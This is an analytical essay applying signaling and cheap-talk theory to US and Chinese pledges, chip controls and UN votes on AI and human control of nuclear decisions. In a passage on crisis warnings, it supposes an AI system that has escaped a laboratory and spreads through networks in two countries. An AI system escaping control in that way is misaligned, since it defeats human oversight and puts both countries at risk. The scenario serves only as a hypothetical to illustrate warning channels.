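# Costly signals and cheap talk in US and Chinese conduct on AI agreements

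## What the two governments are trying to learn about each other

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence, and since 2023 both governments have said repeatedly, at summits, at the United Nations and to each other, that people must keep control of it. It is much harder to tell whether either would accept restrictions that the other could check.

In one week of November 2026, the two governments competed over AI while also talking about cooperating on it. On Monday 16 November, the US Commerce Department released a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in data centers abroad. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) gave its expected starting date as 19 November. That day, President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping had a warm meeting in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic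 Cooperation (APEC) summit. Beijing had threatened countermeasures over the chip rule two days earlier, but its account of the meeting didn't mention chips and called for joint work to keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in an interview that the two leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions made with AI. He also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

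Each government wants to know whether the other would accept a binding limit, and each stands to gain from seeming willing even if it is not. An official in Beijing could read that week in two ways. Washington might be willing to accept limits on both countries and have tightened the chip rules to strengthen its bargaining position, or it might intend to win and accept no limits at all. An official in Washington has the same problem interpreting Xi's call for human control. A government that wanted limits would be as likely to make that call as one that wanted only the Americans to slow down.

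Either government could misjudge whether the other is willing to hold back its AI laboratories. It might then restrain its own laboratories while its rival's continue, or race against a rival that was ready to stop.

The main events of 2023 were a summit on military AI in The Hague (February), China's Global AI Governance Initiative (October), and the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and a meeting between Xi and President Joe Biden at Woodside, California (both November). Those of 2024 were a US-led resolution on AI in the UN General Assembly (March), US-China talks in Geneva (May), a China-led resolution (July) and another Biden-Xi meeting, in Lima (November). The Paris AI Action Summit (February) and China's Global AI Governance Action Plan (July) followed in 2025. A Coruña and New Delhi hosted summits in February 2026. The Straits Times lists Trump-Xi meetings later that year in Beijing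 in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, with a fourth due in Miami in December.

### Signals and types

The vocabulary for this problem comes from signaling theory, which a simple example can illustrate. A family wants a new kitchen by June and asks a builder whether he can finish it in time. He says yes. He may have a free spring, or he may have already taken on too many jobs and need the deposit. The family cannot tell which is true because it cannot see his order book.

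That hidden fact about the builder is called his type. In AI, a government's type is whether it is willing to accept binding limits. A signal is a statement or act from which someone else, here a rival state, draws conclusions about what the sender wants or will do. The builder's yes is a signal, and so is his van outside another house every morning, though he never meant it as one.

The builder's promise to finish by June is also cheap talk, meaning a message that takes no sacrifice to send, that the listener cannot check, and that carries no penalty if it proves false. An overbooked builder would make the promise as readily as one whose spring is free. So the family proposes a contract clause that takes $500 off the bill for every week past June. The builder with a free spring signs because he expects never to pay. The overbooked builder works out what he would owe and finds a reason not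 to sign. Signing is therefore a costly signal. In AI agreements, a costly signal is an act that an unwilling state would not copy because it would lose too much by doing so.

The free builder loses nothing by signing. How much an act reveals depends on what the wrong type of sender would lose by it. The family would learn very little from a clause worth $5 a week, because both builders would sign it. CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses a looser definition in its work on AI. It counts any statement or action as a costly signal if the sender would lose something by backing down, and its examples include policy statements and votes in multilateral bodies. On the stricter definition, a public vote at the United Nations qualifies only if an unwilling government would have minded casting it.

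A binding limit is a restriction whose breach others could detect and which a state could not drop without harm to itself. The builder's penalty clause is a small example. It would not constrain him if nobody could tell that he had broken his word, or if he could walk away from the deadline without consequence. A cap on the computing power used to train a model, with inspectors in the data centers and agreed penalties for leaving, would be a binding limit. A declaration that AI should stay under human control is not one, because it does not specify what would count as a breach.

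One way the comparison with a builder fails is that a government's type can change. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States could reassure its rivals about powerful AI, notes that formal models of signaling usually hold a state's type fixed, whereas real officials leave office and those who stay change their minds. Trump came close to conceding this in Shenzhen when he told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Anything Beijing learns about this administration therefore only partly applies to the next one.

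Companies build most of the systems in question, and their motives can differ from their government's. A rival government may not treat that difference as important. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military analysts' discussions of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, in which the analysts treated a private firm's capabilities as an extension of American state power. If that habit persists, what an American laboratory does can affect Beijing's view of Washington even if nobody in Washington approved it.

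### Why asking does not settle it

The simplest way for the two governments to learn about each other would be to ask. The political scientist James Fearon considered the same idea about war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Because fighting is costly, there should usually be some settlement that both sides prefer to it. Fearon asked why, if wars start because leaders misjudge one another, the leaders do not correct the misjudgment beforehand by talking. In his example, German leaders in 1914 could have asked the British and the Russians what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia.

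Fearon's answer is that states have an incentive to misrepresent what they privately know, which he shows with a small model. State A can seize part of whatever it and State B dispute, and B then either accepts the loss or goes to war. A does not know how costly B would find a war, so it does not know how much it can safely take. Suppose B can first announce, at no cost, which of its interests it would fight for. If A believed the announcement and took less whenever B sounded resolute, B would do best to sound resolute whatever its real intentions, and A would learn nothing. Leaving aside cases in which A chooses at random how much to take, A takes the same amount whatever B announces, and the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing. Fearon grants that costless words can change the outcome in some other kinds of bargaining.

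Fearon was writing about willingness to fight, where governments are often tempted to look tougher than they are. With limits on AI, they are more often tempted to look more accommodating than they are, but his argument still applies. Suppose Washington relaxed its chip controls whenever Beijing declared itself ready for binding limits. China would make the declaration whether or not it was ready, in order to get the chips, so Washington could not treat the declaration as evidence. Beijing would face the same problem if it slowed its own laboratories whenever an American president said he was ready. Seeming willing can also bring rewards that do not depend on the rival, such as goodwill among smaller countries or calmer voters at home.

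A government that would accept limits may also hide its willingness, either to get better terms or because its supporters would punish a concession. This makes it hard to tell from Trump's remarks that week whether he would accept limits. VOA, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, quoted him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. (SI is short for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI since September 2026.) Yet after the summit he told a Fox News correspondent that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", a remark that Frudd (2026) included in *Bessent*, a report for The Epoch Times.

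The Euronews headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) fairly describes what the two men said at the summit, but it is weak evidence of who would accept a binding limit. In the Global Times account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi asked both countries to guard against safety risks and to ensure that AI always remains under human control. He named no restriction, so a Chinese government could have said this whether or not it would accept a binding limit. Trump's refusal is arguably a little more informative, because he gave up whatever goodwill a softer line would have earned him abroad. But he may have been earning goodwill at home, among companies and voters who dislike regulation. He also refused only global regulation, which leaves open what he would accept in an agreement with China alone.

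### What is different about AI

Two features of the technology make this worse than it would be for, say, warships. The first is that outsiders can see very little. A satellite photograph can show a large data center, but not what its chips are computing or for whom. The November chip rule illustrates the difficulty. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, presented it as a way to stop companies from getting around existing controls by renting computing power in third countries. According to National Law Review, applying the rule means exporters are expected to keep records of how a foreign data center vets its customers, including who ultimately owns them. If Washington needs such records to find out who is using American chips, it will have even more trouble learning what a Chinese laboratory is training on Chinese ones. Beijing can read what American companies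 publish, but it learns little from this about unreleased models or classified work.

An early lead in AI may also be very valuable. Patell and Guest describe a possible compounding effect, in which a small initial lead grows into a much larger one. Some writers expect this to end in a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that one country could get its way on everything and keep that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that such an advantage is possible, since the leading country would also have to be safe from nuclear retaliation. But the belief that it is possible is enough to complicate signaling. The more a government thinks it could gain from being ahead, the more it benefits from a rival's restraint, and the more it will sacrifice to look restrained itself until it has the lead. A sacrifice that would have deterred an unwilling state in an ordinary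 dispute may not deter it here. "Whoever wins SI wins," Trump told reporters after the summit, according to Frudd. That too was only a remark, but officials in Beijing have to allow for the possibility that he means it.

Even if each government could reliably learn the other's type, part of the problem would remain. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies to AI both of Fearon's reasons for war between rational states. The first is that states have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it. The second is the commitment problem, in which two states that understand each other perfectly may still fail to reach a deal because one of them will later have good reason to break it. The post gives more weight to commitment. This is why the definition of a binding limit should include what a government would lose by dropping it. A government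 that accepts this potential loss shows its rival something about its current intentions and gives its own successors a reason to keep the bargain.

### Three meanings of "willing"

When officials or reporters describe a government as willing to cooperate on AI, they may mean any of three very different things for a rival to learn: that the government will talk, that it will make a voluntary pledge, or that it will accept binding commitments and let others check its compliance.

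Both governments are willing to talk. They held a first AI dialogue in September 2026, led by Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, and the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that they had set the next one for 27 November. Bessent expected the dialogue to cover testing methods and a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such a channel could be valuable in a crisis, but a government unwilling to be bound by an agreement would also want one, to avoid misunderstandings and learn what the other side is doing. In September, Trump agreed to the alert system with Xi but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, as ChinaTechNews noted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

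A voluntary pledge goes further, because a government promises something about its own conduct. But that government also judges whether it has kept the promise. Biden and Xi made such a pledge in November 2024, when they agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, as the Czech site Centrum.cz recalled in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The understanding that Bessent announced in 2026 is another such pledge, and TechRadar observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor it. Both governments may be sincere and may keep their word, but neither could tell if the other broke it.

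To be bound and checked, a government has to agree to a restriction that outsiders can observe, let them inspect, and accept that it will lose something if it leaves. An unwilling government has particular reason to avoid all of this, since inspectors might find what it meant to hide and it would expect to suffer the losses from leaving. Each government most needs to know whether the other is willing to accept these terms, but this is also the hardest thing to establish, partly because a willing government has reasons to hesitate too. Inspectors who can confirm that a laboratory respects a limit may also see things that its owners want to keep secret, and CSET counts this tension between transparency and security among the main trade-offs of costly signaling. A government might therefore turn inspectors away because it plans to cheat or because it fears spies.

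## When words inform and when they do not

The economist Michael Spence used the job market to explain how costly signals work. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, considered an employer who cannot tell how productive an applicant is until some time after hiring, and so has to judge by what the applicant shows. Spence called attributes that applicants cannot change, such as age, "indices", and kept the word "signals" for things they choose, such as education. States have indices too. Trager (2016), in *The Diplomacy of War and Peace*, gives the examples of population and resources, which a government cannot adjust to create an impression the way it can adjust what its diplomats say.

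In Spence's example, one group of workers produces 1 and another produces 2. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. The employer pays 2 to anyone who has a required amount of education and 1 to everyone else. If the requirement is 1.5 units, a less productive worker would have to spend 1.5 to earn an extra 1, so he doesn't get the education. A more productive worker would spend only 0.75 to earn the same extra 1, so he does. The employer can now tell the two groups apart, even though education adds nothing to what anyone produces in this example.

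### The separation condition

The same comparison works for a state that is willing to accept binding limits on AI and a state that is not. Let V be what a state gains if its rival believes that it is willing, and let c be what some act costs it. A state takes the act if c is no greater than V. The act separates the types, meaning that only the willing state takes it, if both of these hold:

- for the willing state, c ≤ V
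- for the unwilling state, c > V

If both types take the act, it pools them, and the rival learns nothing from seeing it.

A high cost alone does not make an act convincing. Suppose that being believed is worth 60 to both types of state. If the act costs each of them 50, both will do it, and if it costs 70, neither will. When both types face the same cost and gain the same benefit, they make the same choice, so observers cannot use the act to tell them apart. For example, a government may spend a lot of money on an AI safety summit, but a government unwilling to cooperate would have to spend just as much to host it.

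An act can separate the two types only if they lose or gain different amounts from it. Inspections, for example, would inconvenience both states and risk leaks, but the unwilling state also stands to lose any program it meant to hide. If the willing state would lose 50 from inspections and the unwilling state 80, and each would still gain 60 from being believed, only the willing state lets the inspectors in.

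The usual explanation for credible threats is that states differ in how much they gain from winning. In the teaching site Game Theory 101's account of resolve, a state that cares less about a dispute will bear less cost to win it, so bearing a high cost shows that a state cares. With limits on AI, unequal gains may instead make signals less credible, because a state that means to race may gain more from its rival's restraint than a willing state gains from an honest agreement. In that case, only a difference in cost can make a signal credible. If being believed is worth 90 to the unwilling state and 60 to the willing one, the signal has to cost the unwilling state more than 90 and the willing state no more than 60.

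Spence also described a case in which every applicant gets the required education, so the employer learns nothing from it. If the employer assumes that anyone without that education is unproductive, even unproductive workers will get it, provided the requirement is low enough. When half of the applicants are unproductive, this can happen with any requirement below half a unit of education. International declarations can become requirements of this kind, which governments sign because not signing would look bad.

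A willing state may also have no suitable way to signal its willingness. Suppose workers can buy only one unit of education or three. Spence pointed out that one unit is too little to distinguish the groups, and three cost even a productive worker more than the raise is worth. Signaling then fails even though education costs less productive workers more. Governments could face a similar gap between a declaration that anyone would sign and inspections so intrusive that even a willing state would balk at them.

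### How far an act should change a rival's mind

Real acts rarely separate willing states from unwilling ones completely, because some willing states don't take them and some unwilling states do. A rival therefore has to estimate the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the act is from a willing state than from an unwilling one. It can then use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, to update its estimate of how likely the state is to be willing.

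Suppose an official in Washington thinks there is a 30 percent chance that China is willing to accept binding limits, and Beijing then issues a declaration in favor of human control of AI. (The figures in this example are invented, and an official in Beijing could make the same calculation about the United States.) The official in Washington estimates that 90 percent of willing states would issue such a declaration, and that 80 percent of unwilling states would too. Out of 100 states like China, 30 would be willing, and 27 of those would issue the declaration. The other 70 would be unwilling, and 56 of those would issue it. Willing states would account for 27 of the 83 declarations, so the official's estimate should rise from 30 percent to about 33 percent.

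Suppose that Beijing does something that 60 percent of willing states would do but only 10 percent of unwilling ones. Of the same 100 states, 18 willing and 7 unwilling ones would do it. Since 18 of those 25 are willing, the estimate should rise to 72 percent. The likelihood ratio is 6 for the act and only 1.125 for the declaration.

A government willing to issue one insincere declaration will be willing to issue nine more, so the tenth adds almost nothing to the estimate. Ten declarations would raise the estimate to about 58 percent if they were independent, but they are hardly independent, so the real increase is smaller.

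A good signal can also leave a suspicious rival unconvinced. The same act that moved one official from 30 to 72 percent should move a colleague who started at 5 percent only to 24 percent. The likelihood ratio is also a judgment, and the two sides may judge it differently. In *Roundtable XI-16*, a book discussion published by Maddux, Hall and colleagues (2020), Marcus Holmes gives the example of President Anwar Sadat of Egypt, who visited Israel in 1977. Sadat's foreign minister resigned, the Arab League expelled Egypt, and extremists eventually killed him over the peace deal. Yet Israeli defense officials worried that the visit was a trick, and Prime Minister Menachem Begin remained unconvinced that Sadat wanted peace. The strength of the signal depended on how much the Israelis thought an insincere Egypt would have lost by the visit, and they could disagree with Sadat about that.

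### What costless words can carry

Words that cost nothing sometimes inform as well. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a sender who knows something and a receiver who does not. The receiver hears a costless message and takes an action that affects them both. They showed that the sender never reveals exactly what it knows if its interests differ from the receiver's, but may reveal roughly what it knows, by indicating which of several ranges the truth falls in. Crawford and Sobel also showed a sense in which the messages become more informative as the preferences of the two sides become more alike. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in a *Corrigendum*, found mistakes in their proof that such outcomes exist and supplied a correct one. The theorem stands.)

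Suppose, for example, that an AI system has escaped from a laboratory and is spreading through networks in both countries. Its severity is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 10, and the government of the country where it escaped knows the value. The other government wants its response to match the severity. The first government wants a response one point stronger than that, because it wants the help. If the second government took exact figures at face value, the first would add a point to the true figure. Subtracting a point would not solve this, because the first government would then add two.

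A warning with two grades does work. The first government calls anything below 3 "minor" and anything above 3 "serious". The second government responds to "minor" at 1.5 and to "serious" at 6.5, the middle of each range. When the true severity is exactly 3, the first government would like a response of 4. That is halfway between 1.5 and 6.5, so it has no reason to prefer either word. Below 3 it prefers the milder response and above 3 the stronger one, so it tells the truth. If the two governments' preferred responses differed by only half a point, they could use three grades. If they differed by two and a half points or more, no warning would be credible.

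Accidents are largely a coordination problem, in which both sides do better if the message is true. The alert channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 is meant for such problems. The two governments' interests do not overlap completely, however, because a government might delay a warning that would reveal what its laboratory had been working on.

Hiding a program is a conflict problem. Suppose the two countries have agreed to cap the size of training runs, and one asks the other whether it is secretly exceeding the cap. Compliant and cheating governments both want their rival to hear "no", so both give that answer. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the estimate does not change. The same officials could thus be credible about an accident but not about a training run, even if they are equally honest in both cases.

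### The case that diplomacy informs

Governments put a lot of effort into what they say to rivals, which is odd if such words are so unreliable. Trager examined what British foreign policy officials concluded about other powers in documents they wrote in the 60 years between the Crimean War and the First World War. About half of their conclusions came from diplomatic encounters.

That is good evidence that officials pay attention to talk, but weaker evidence that they learn the truth from it, because the documents record only what officials concluded and the reasons they gave. The count draws on Trager's book *Diplomacy*. In a discussion of the book, the political scientist Anne Sartori points out that diplomats also write to impress their superiors and win arguments, and that a foreign ministry tends to report what it hears through diplomatic channels. Another contributor, Todd Hall, notes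 that the European powers of the time shared highly developed diplomatic customs. American and Chinese officials may not share enough of them for the same messages to work.

Still, there are reasons why costless messages might carry information. Economists call a message costless if sending it does not in itself leave the sender worse off. Trager explains that this holds even if the message leads someone else to take $100 from the sender. Political scientists often call all costless messages cheap talk, even when the sender may suffer for them later. A stricter definition counts a message as cheap talk only if there is no penalty for sending a false one, so some costless messages are not cheap talk.

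One such penalty is a damaged reputation for honesty. In *The Might of the Pen*, Sartori (2002) modeled diplomacy between states that deal with each other repeatedly. A state caught bluffing finds it harder to communicate and is less likely to get what it wants in the near future. States therefore have a reason to be honest about small matters so that others will believe them later about large ones. Spence deliberately left reputation out of his model because job applicants enter the market too rarely to build one, but the United States and China deal with each other often enough to do so.

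Concern for reputation can keep a government honest only if rivals can detect its lies, and secret training runs are hard to detect. The government must also care how others will see it later, and it has little reason to if it expects an early lead in AI to settle everything. Scholars disagree about how much reputation matters between states. Mercer, in *Reputation and international politics*, looked at crises before the First World War and concluded that a nation's reputation is not worth fighting for. *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) reports a close statistical connection between a state's past actions and whether others later start disputes with it. Both works concern what others expect from a state based on its conduct in past disputes, so neither directly tests whether a reputation for honesty makes promises about AI believable.

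Trager's own argument is that a request or a threat can inform because making it is risky. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) observes that states that come to see another state as hostile often build arms, change alliances or even strike first. A private threat may provoke these responses, so a government that does not mean it has less reason to take the risk. Large demands can inform for a similar reason, because they may wreck a compromise that was available. Maddux and colleagues include an example from 1859, when Austria and the kingdom of Piedmont-Sardinia were close to war. Under a proposed compromise, Austria would have pulled back from the border while Piedmont demobilized. Austria refused in private and insisted that Piedmont demobilize first. The British ambassador concluded that there was no hope of Austria accepting any such compromise.

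A government that privately proposes a halfway settlement on AI has given up its best outcome, which is some evidence that it will make concessions. It also risks looking ready to concede more. Trager argues that in 1938 Britain's first concessions led German leaders to expect further ones. If Beijing privately offered a cap on training runs with inspectors to check it, Washington might treat the concession as settled and ask for more, or it might accept. A specific offer is more informative than a general call for cooperation because acceptance would be awkward for a government that had not meant the offer.

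This argument has limits too. In *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (2011), Trager grants that a threat between bitter adversaries sometimes changes no one's mind if it carries no direct costs. Brian Rathbun, another of the book's reviewers, asks why a rational government would break off talks over an excessive demand when it could make a counteroffer, and suspects that the theory implicitly relies on spite. Trager replies that it needs only certain shared expectations about how the other side will react, but Washington and Beijing may lack those expectations on a subject as new as AI. Holmes notes that most of Trager's cases concern what a state intended over the following days, weeks or months, whereas a limit on AI would have to last for years.

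Shuhei Kurizaki's *Efficient Secrecy* (2007) gives a reason for states to talk in private. Making a threat privately looks weak, because a confident leader could make it in public and stake his reputation on it. But as Sartori summarizes the argument for Maddux and colleagues, states sometimes accept looking weak to reach an agreement. Either side can give way more easily when the public isn't watching. An American president could ask what inspections China would tolerate without first defending the idea to his own party, and Chinese officials could answer without appearing to yield to American pressure. However, voters and allies cannot punish a leader for breaking a promise they never heard, so private talk is better suited to finding out whether a deal is possible than to holding anyone to it. Because such talks are private, the published record may also understate what the two governments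 know about each other.

### One message, two audiences

Public statements about AI reach the rival and the people at home at the same time. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) asked how the presence of one audience changes what another can believe. In their model, the speaker knows which of two situations is true, each listener acts on what she believes, and the speaker cares about both reactions. A statement is credible if the speaker benefits from telling the truth in both situations. When the speaker addresses both audiences together, credibility depends on the sum of the speaker's payoffs from their two reactions.

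Suppose many of a president's supporters dislike binding limits, and he says publicly whether his government would accept one. The table gives invented figures for how much better off he is if he tells the truth than if he lies.

| Who hears it | If he is willing | If he is unwilling | Credible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival alone | +3 | −2 | No |
| His supporters alone | −1 | +3 | No |
| Both together | +2 | +1 | Yes |

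A president who is unwilling to reach an agreement would claim to be willing if he were speaking only to the rival, and a willing president would deny it if he were speaking only to his supporters. When he speaks to both at once, either lie would hurt him more with one audience than it would help him with the other, so his statement becomes believable. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

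The result depends on a domestic audience that notices the statement and cares about it. If supporters do not care either way, their row in the table is zero and the public statement is no more informative than the private one. This is a reason to give little weight to declarations that AI should remain under human control, which few voters anywhere would oppose. Trump's remark to Fox News about "moderate regulations" is slightly more informative than it would have been in a communiqué, since some of his supporters dislike regulation of any kind. But "moderate" could mean almost anything, and he probably lost little support by saying it.

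A second audience can also stop a government from speaking honestly when it would have done so in private, which Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. In the example of the warning about an escaped AI system, suppose both governments want the system contained, and the government responsible gains 2 by telling its rival the truth. If it would lose 4 by admitting the accident at home, it will not announce the accident publicly, though it might well telephone the rival. Farrell and Gibbons suggest that treaty negotiations held entirely in public could become mere posturing for the same reason.

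In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov tested games like these in a laboratory. Senders passed on more information in games where theory allows honest communication than in games where it does not, and adding a listener changed what they communicated. The experiment suggests that ordinary people respond to a second audience without doing the mathematics, though heads of government may behave differently.

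A speaker with two audiences sometimes does best by telling neither anything. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a boss with one promotion and two candidates. If he says who will get it, the other leaves, but both may stay in hope if he says nothing. A government might likewise be vague about limits on AI because a clear statement either way would drive the rival out of negotiations or upset its own supporters.

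### Reading silence and refusal

Bayes' rule also applies to what governments fail to do. When nearly every government signs a statement, an official learns more from a failure to sign than from a signature. In the earlier example, 10 percent of willing states and 20 percent of unwilling ones would not issue the declaration. Out of 100 states, that is 3 willing and 14 unwilling. An official who expected the declaration and did not get it should therefore lower the estimate of willingness from 30 percent to about 18, whereas the declaration would have raised it by only about 3 points.

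When an act is very demanding, by contrast, acceptance changes the estimate more than refusal does. Suppose fear of spies is so strong that only 20 percent of willing states and 5 percent of unwilling ones would admit foreign inspectors. A refusal should then lower the estimated chance that a state is willing from 30 percent to only about 27 percent, because most willing states would have refused too. An acceptance would raise it to 63 percent.

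The more often a willing state would also refuse, the less a refusal shows that a state is unwilling. A willing state might refuse to endorse a declaration because it dislikes the sponsor, or because it takes promises seriously and finds the text too vague to keep. It might reject a limit in order to negotiate better terms. Governments sometimes give their reasons for refusing, but they have an incentive to choose flattering ones.

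Silence is most damaging when the silent party could have proved its case. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts models like Crawford and Sobel's with two older ones, by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom (both 1981), in which listeners can verify claims, so a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie. Suppose every government could prove the size of its largest training run. The government with the smallest run would publish the figure. The next smallest would then publish too, so that nobody assumed its run was larger than it was, and so on until only the government with the most to hide kept quiet. Neither Washington nor Beijing can prove the size of its runs today, so their silence does not justify the same suspicion. Silence will justify it if the two governments ever agree on a reliable way to verify computing power.

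Rivals can interpret a government's omissions in the same way. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock 2023), which is about AI companies, argues that the content of a message depends partly on the messages the sender did not send. If an official could have said "we would accept inspectors" but instead said "we support dialogue", a rival may reasonably ask why the official chose the weaker statement.

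Finally, a government can stay wrong about what the other would accept if it never asks. Spence pointed out that an employer can hold a mistaken belief about highly educated applicants indefinitely if no applicant ever gets that much education, because the employer never sees evidence against it. Similarly, if Washington never proposes inspections because it is sure Beijing would refuse, it won't learn whether it was right. Beijing can be just as sure, with as little evidence, that no American president would let Chinese inspectors into a US data center.

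## Pledges of human control over nuclear and military decisions

Few governments would want a machine to decide whether to use their nuclear weapons, so a promise that humans will decide is easy to believe. But it may reveal little about whether a government would accept binding limits on AI. The United States and China have taken positions on human control three times, in a statement by their presidents in November 2024, in a UN General Assembly vote in December 2025, and in the understanding that Bessent announced after the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026. To judge how much each position reveals, an official on either side would want to know what the other government gave up, what would count as a breach, who could detect one, and who would punish it.

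### The statement of November 2024

When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The White House included the statement in its published summary of the meeting and the official Chinese summary echoed it, so neither government can easily claim that the other made it up. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) later recorded it as an affirmation by both countries.

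American officials had wanted such a statement for at least six months. In May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, publicly urged China and Russia to match a commitment that the United States, Britain and France had already made. The American commitment goes back at least to the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a published account of US nuclear policy, so the United States gave up nothing new in Lima. China did at least make a commitment that American officials thought it had not yet stated clearly.

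The older commitment is also broader than the Lima statement, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered at the UN on behalf of all three countries, the older commitment covers "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about their use. If an AI program gave a president a false warning of incoming missiles and no person had checked it, the three countries would have broken their commitment. It would be debatable whether anyone had broken the Lima statement, since the president would still have made the decision.

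A government would clearly break a pledge of human control if it gave an AI system authority to launch weapons by itself, but other breaches are hard to define. Suppose an AI system reports an attack and recommends a response, and a leader with five minutes to decide approves it. The government could say that it had kept its promise because a person gave the order. Yet Mennesson and Harjani, writing for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, warn that people under pressure may rely too heavily on such recommendations, which can look more objective than human assessments. They also note that AI can shorten the time available for deliberation and diplomacy.

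Outsiders would struggle to detect even that. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) includes the sensors that warn of an attack, the planning of a response and the links that carry orders. Governments keep these systems isolated and secret. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) relied partly on technical journals, media and industry reports to survey the use of AI in the nuclear systems of China, India and the United States, because official positions were unclear. A spy or defector might reveal a breach. Otherwise, the first public evidence might be a launch, too late for a penalty to matter.

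Biden and Xi did not agree on a penalty for a breach. Either government could respond to a suspected breach by canceling talks or automating its own systems, but it could do that without the statement. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), India's delegate described national moratoria on producing material for nuclear weapons as voluntary, reversible and not verifiable. All three descriptions also fit the Lima statement, which is close to pure cheap talk.

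### Was the statement worth having?

There is still a reasonable case that it was. The two governments had never said this together before. In resolution 80/23, the Assembly took note of their words and urged "other similar explicit declarations", so diplomats could ask other nuclear powers to match what the two had said at one summit. Officials in either country would also have agreed words to cite if they objected to a future system in the other.

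The American commitment to human control has also outlasted the president who made the Lima statement. In October 2025 the Trump administration joined France and Britain in restating their shared position. This should slightly reassure Chinese officials who worry that each new president will drop the last one's promises. However, the three governments did not mention the Lima statement.

The statement is also probably sincere, because neither government wants the other's software to draw it into a nuclear war. If American officers saw ambiguous activity at a Chinese missile base, the statement would give them a little more reason to think a person was in charge and that a phone call might help.

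China could have agreed to the statement in May, but its long delay does not show that agreeing was a costly signal. Beijing may have wanted a concession in return, disliked adopting an American formula, or preferred to say as little as possible about its nuclear forces. Any of these reasons could have made a Chinese government hesitate, whether or not it would accept binding limits on AI.

The case against giving the statement much weight is that both governments promised only what they already did. A US president, who alone can order a nuclear strike, has little reason to give that power to a computer, and neither does a Chinese leadership that insists on the Communist Party's control of the army. Both therefore have reason to keep humans in charge, whether or not they would let inspectors into their AI laboratories.

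The statement should therefore barely change an official's estimate of whether the other side is willing to accept binding limits on AI. Suppose the official starts at 30 percent, and that 95 percent of willing governments and 90 percent of unwilling ones would make the statement. (These figures are invented, like the ones below.) The estimate should then rise only to about 31 percent. The statement may make a nuclear accident slightly less likely, which is a good reason to have made it, but it is very weak evidence of willingness to accept limits on AI.

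### Why neither government voted for resolution 80/23

On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution calling for human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the opponents as the United States, Britain, France, Russia, North Korea, Israel, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no country with nuclear weapons voted in favor.

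The Assembly's disarmament committee had already approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, as reported by Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. (Klare dates that vote to 6 November, but France's explanation, which it submitted as a statement "after the vote", carries the date 31 October.)

The Assembly's demand for human control went further than what Biden and Xi had promised. This may explain why the United States opposed it barely a year after Biden had affirmed the same principle, and why China would not support it either.

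| Text | What humans must control |
|---|---|
| Biden-Xi statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| American, British and French commitment | All actions critical to informing and carrying out that decision |
| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | Command, control and communications systems for nuclear weapons, including those that use AI |

A government could keep the Lima promise and still object to the resolution because, for example, it might want software to sort satellite images or route messages without a person overseeing every step. The Assembly also urged nuclear-armed states that had not already done so to publish policies and doctrines on human control. These were to explain how the control would work in practice and rule out systems that start a decision to use nuclear weapons on their own. It asked governments to report on these measures voluntarily, as far as national security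 allowed.

The resolution is also partly about disarmament. It opens by reaffirming that the total elimination of nuclear weapons is the only absolute guarantee against their use, and it repeats the words "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" in each of its first three numbered paragraphs. A government could support human control of its arsenal but not want to endorse a text that treats the arsenal as temporary.

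That may have influenced the American vote, but the three Western powers gave a different reason. France, speaking for all three, objected that the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. It also said that they shared the ultimate goal of a world without nuclear weapons. In the same speech, it complained about the disarmament language in several other drafts, so the three would probably have complained about it here too if it had been their main concern.

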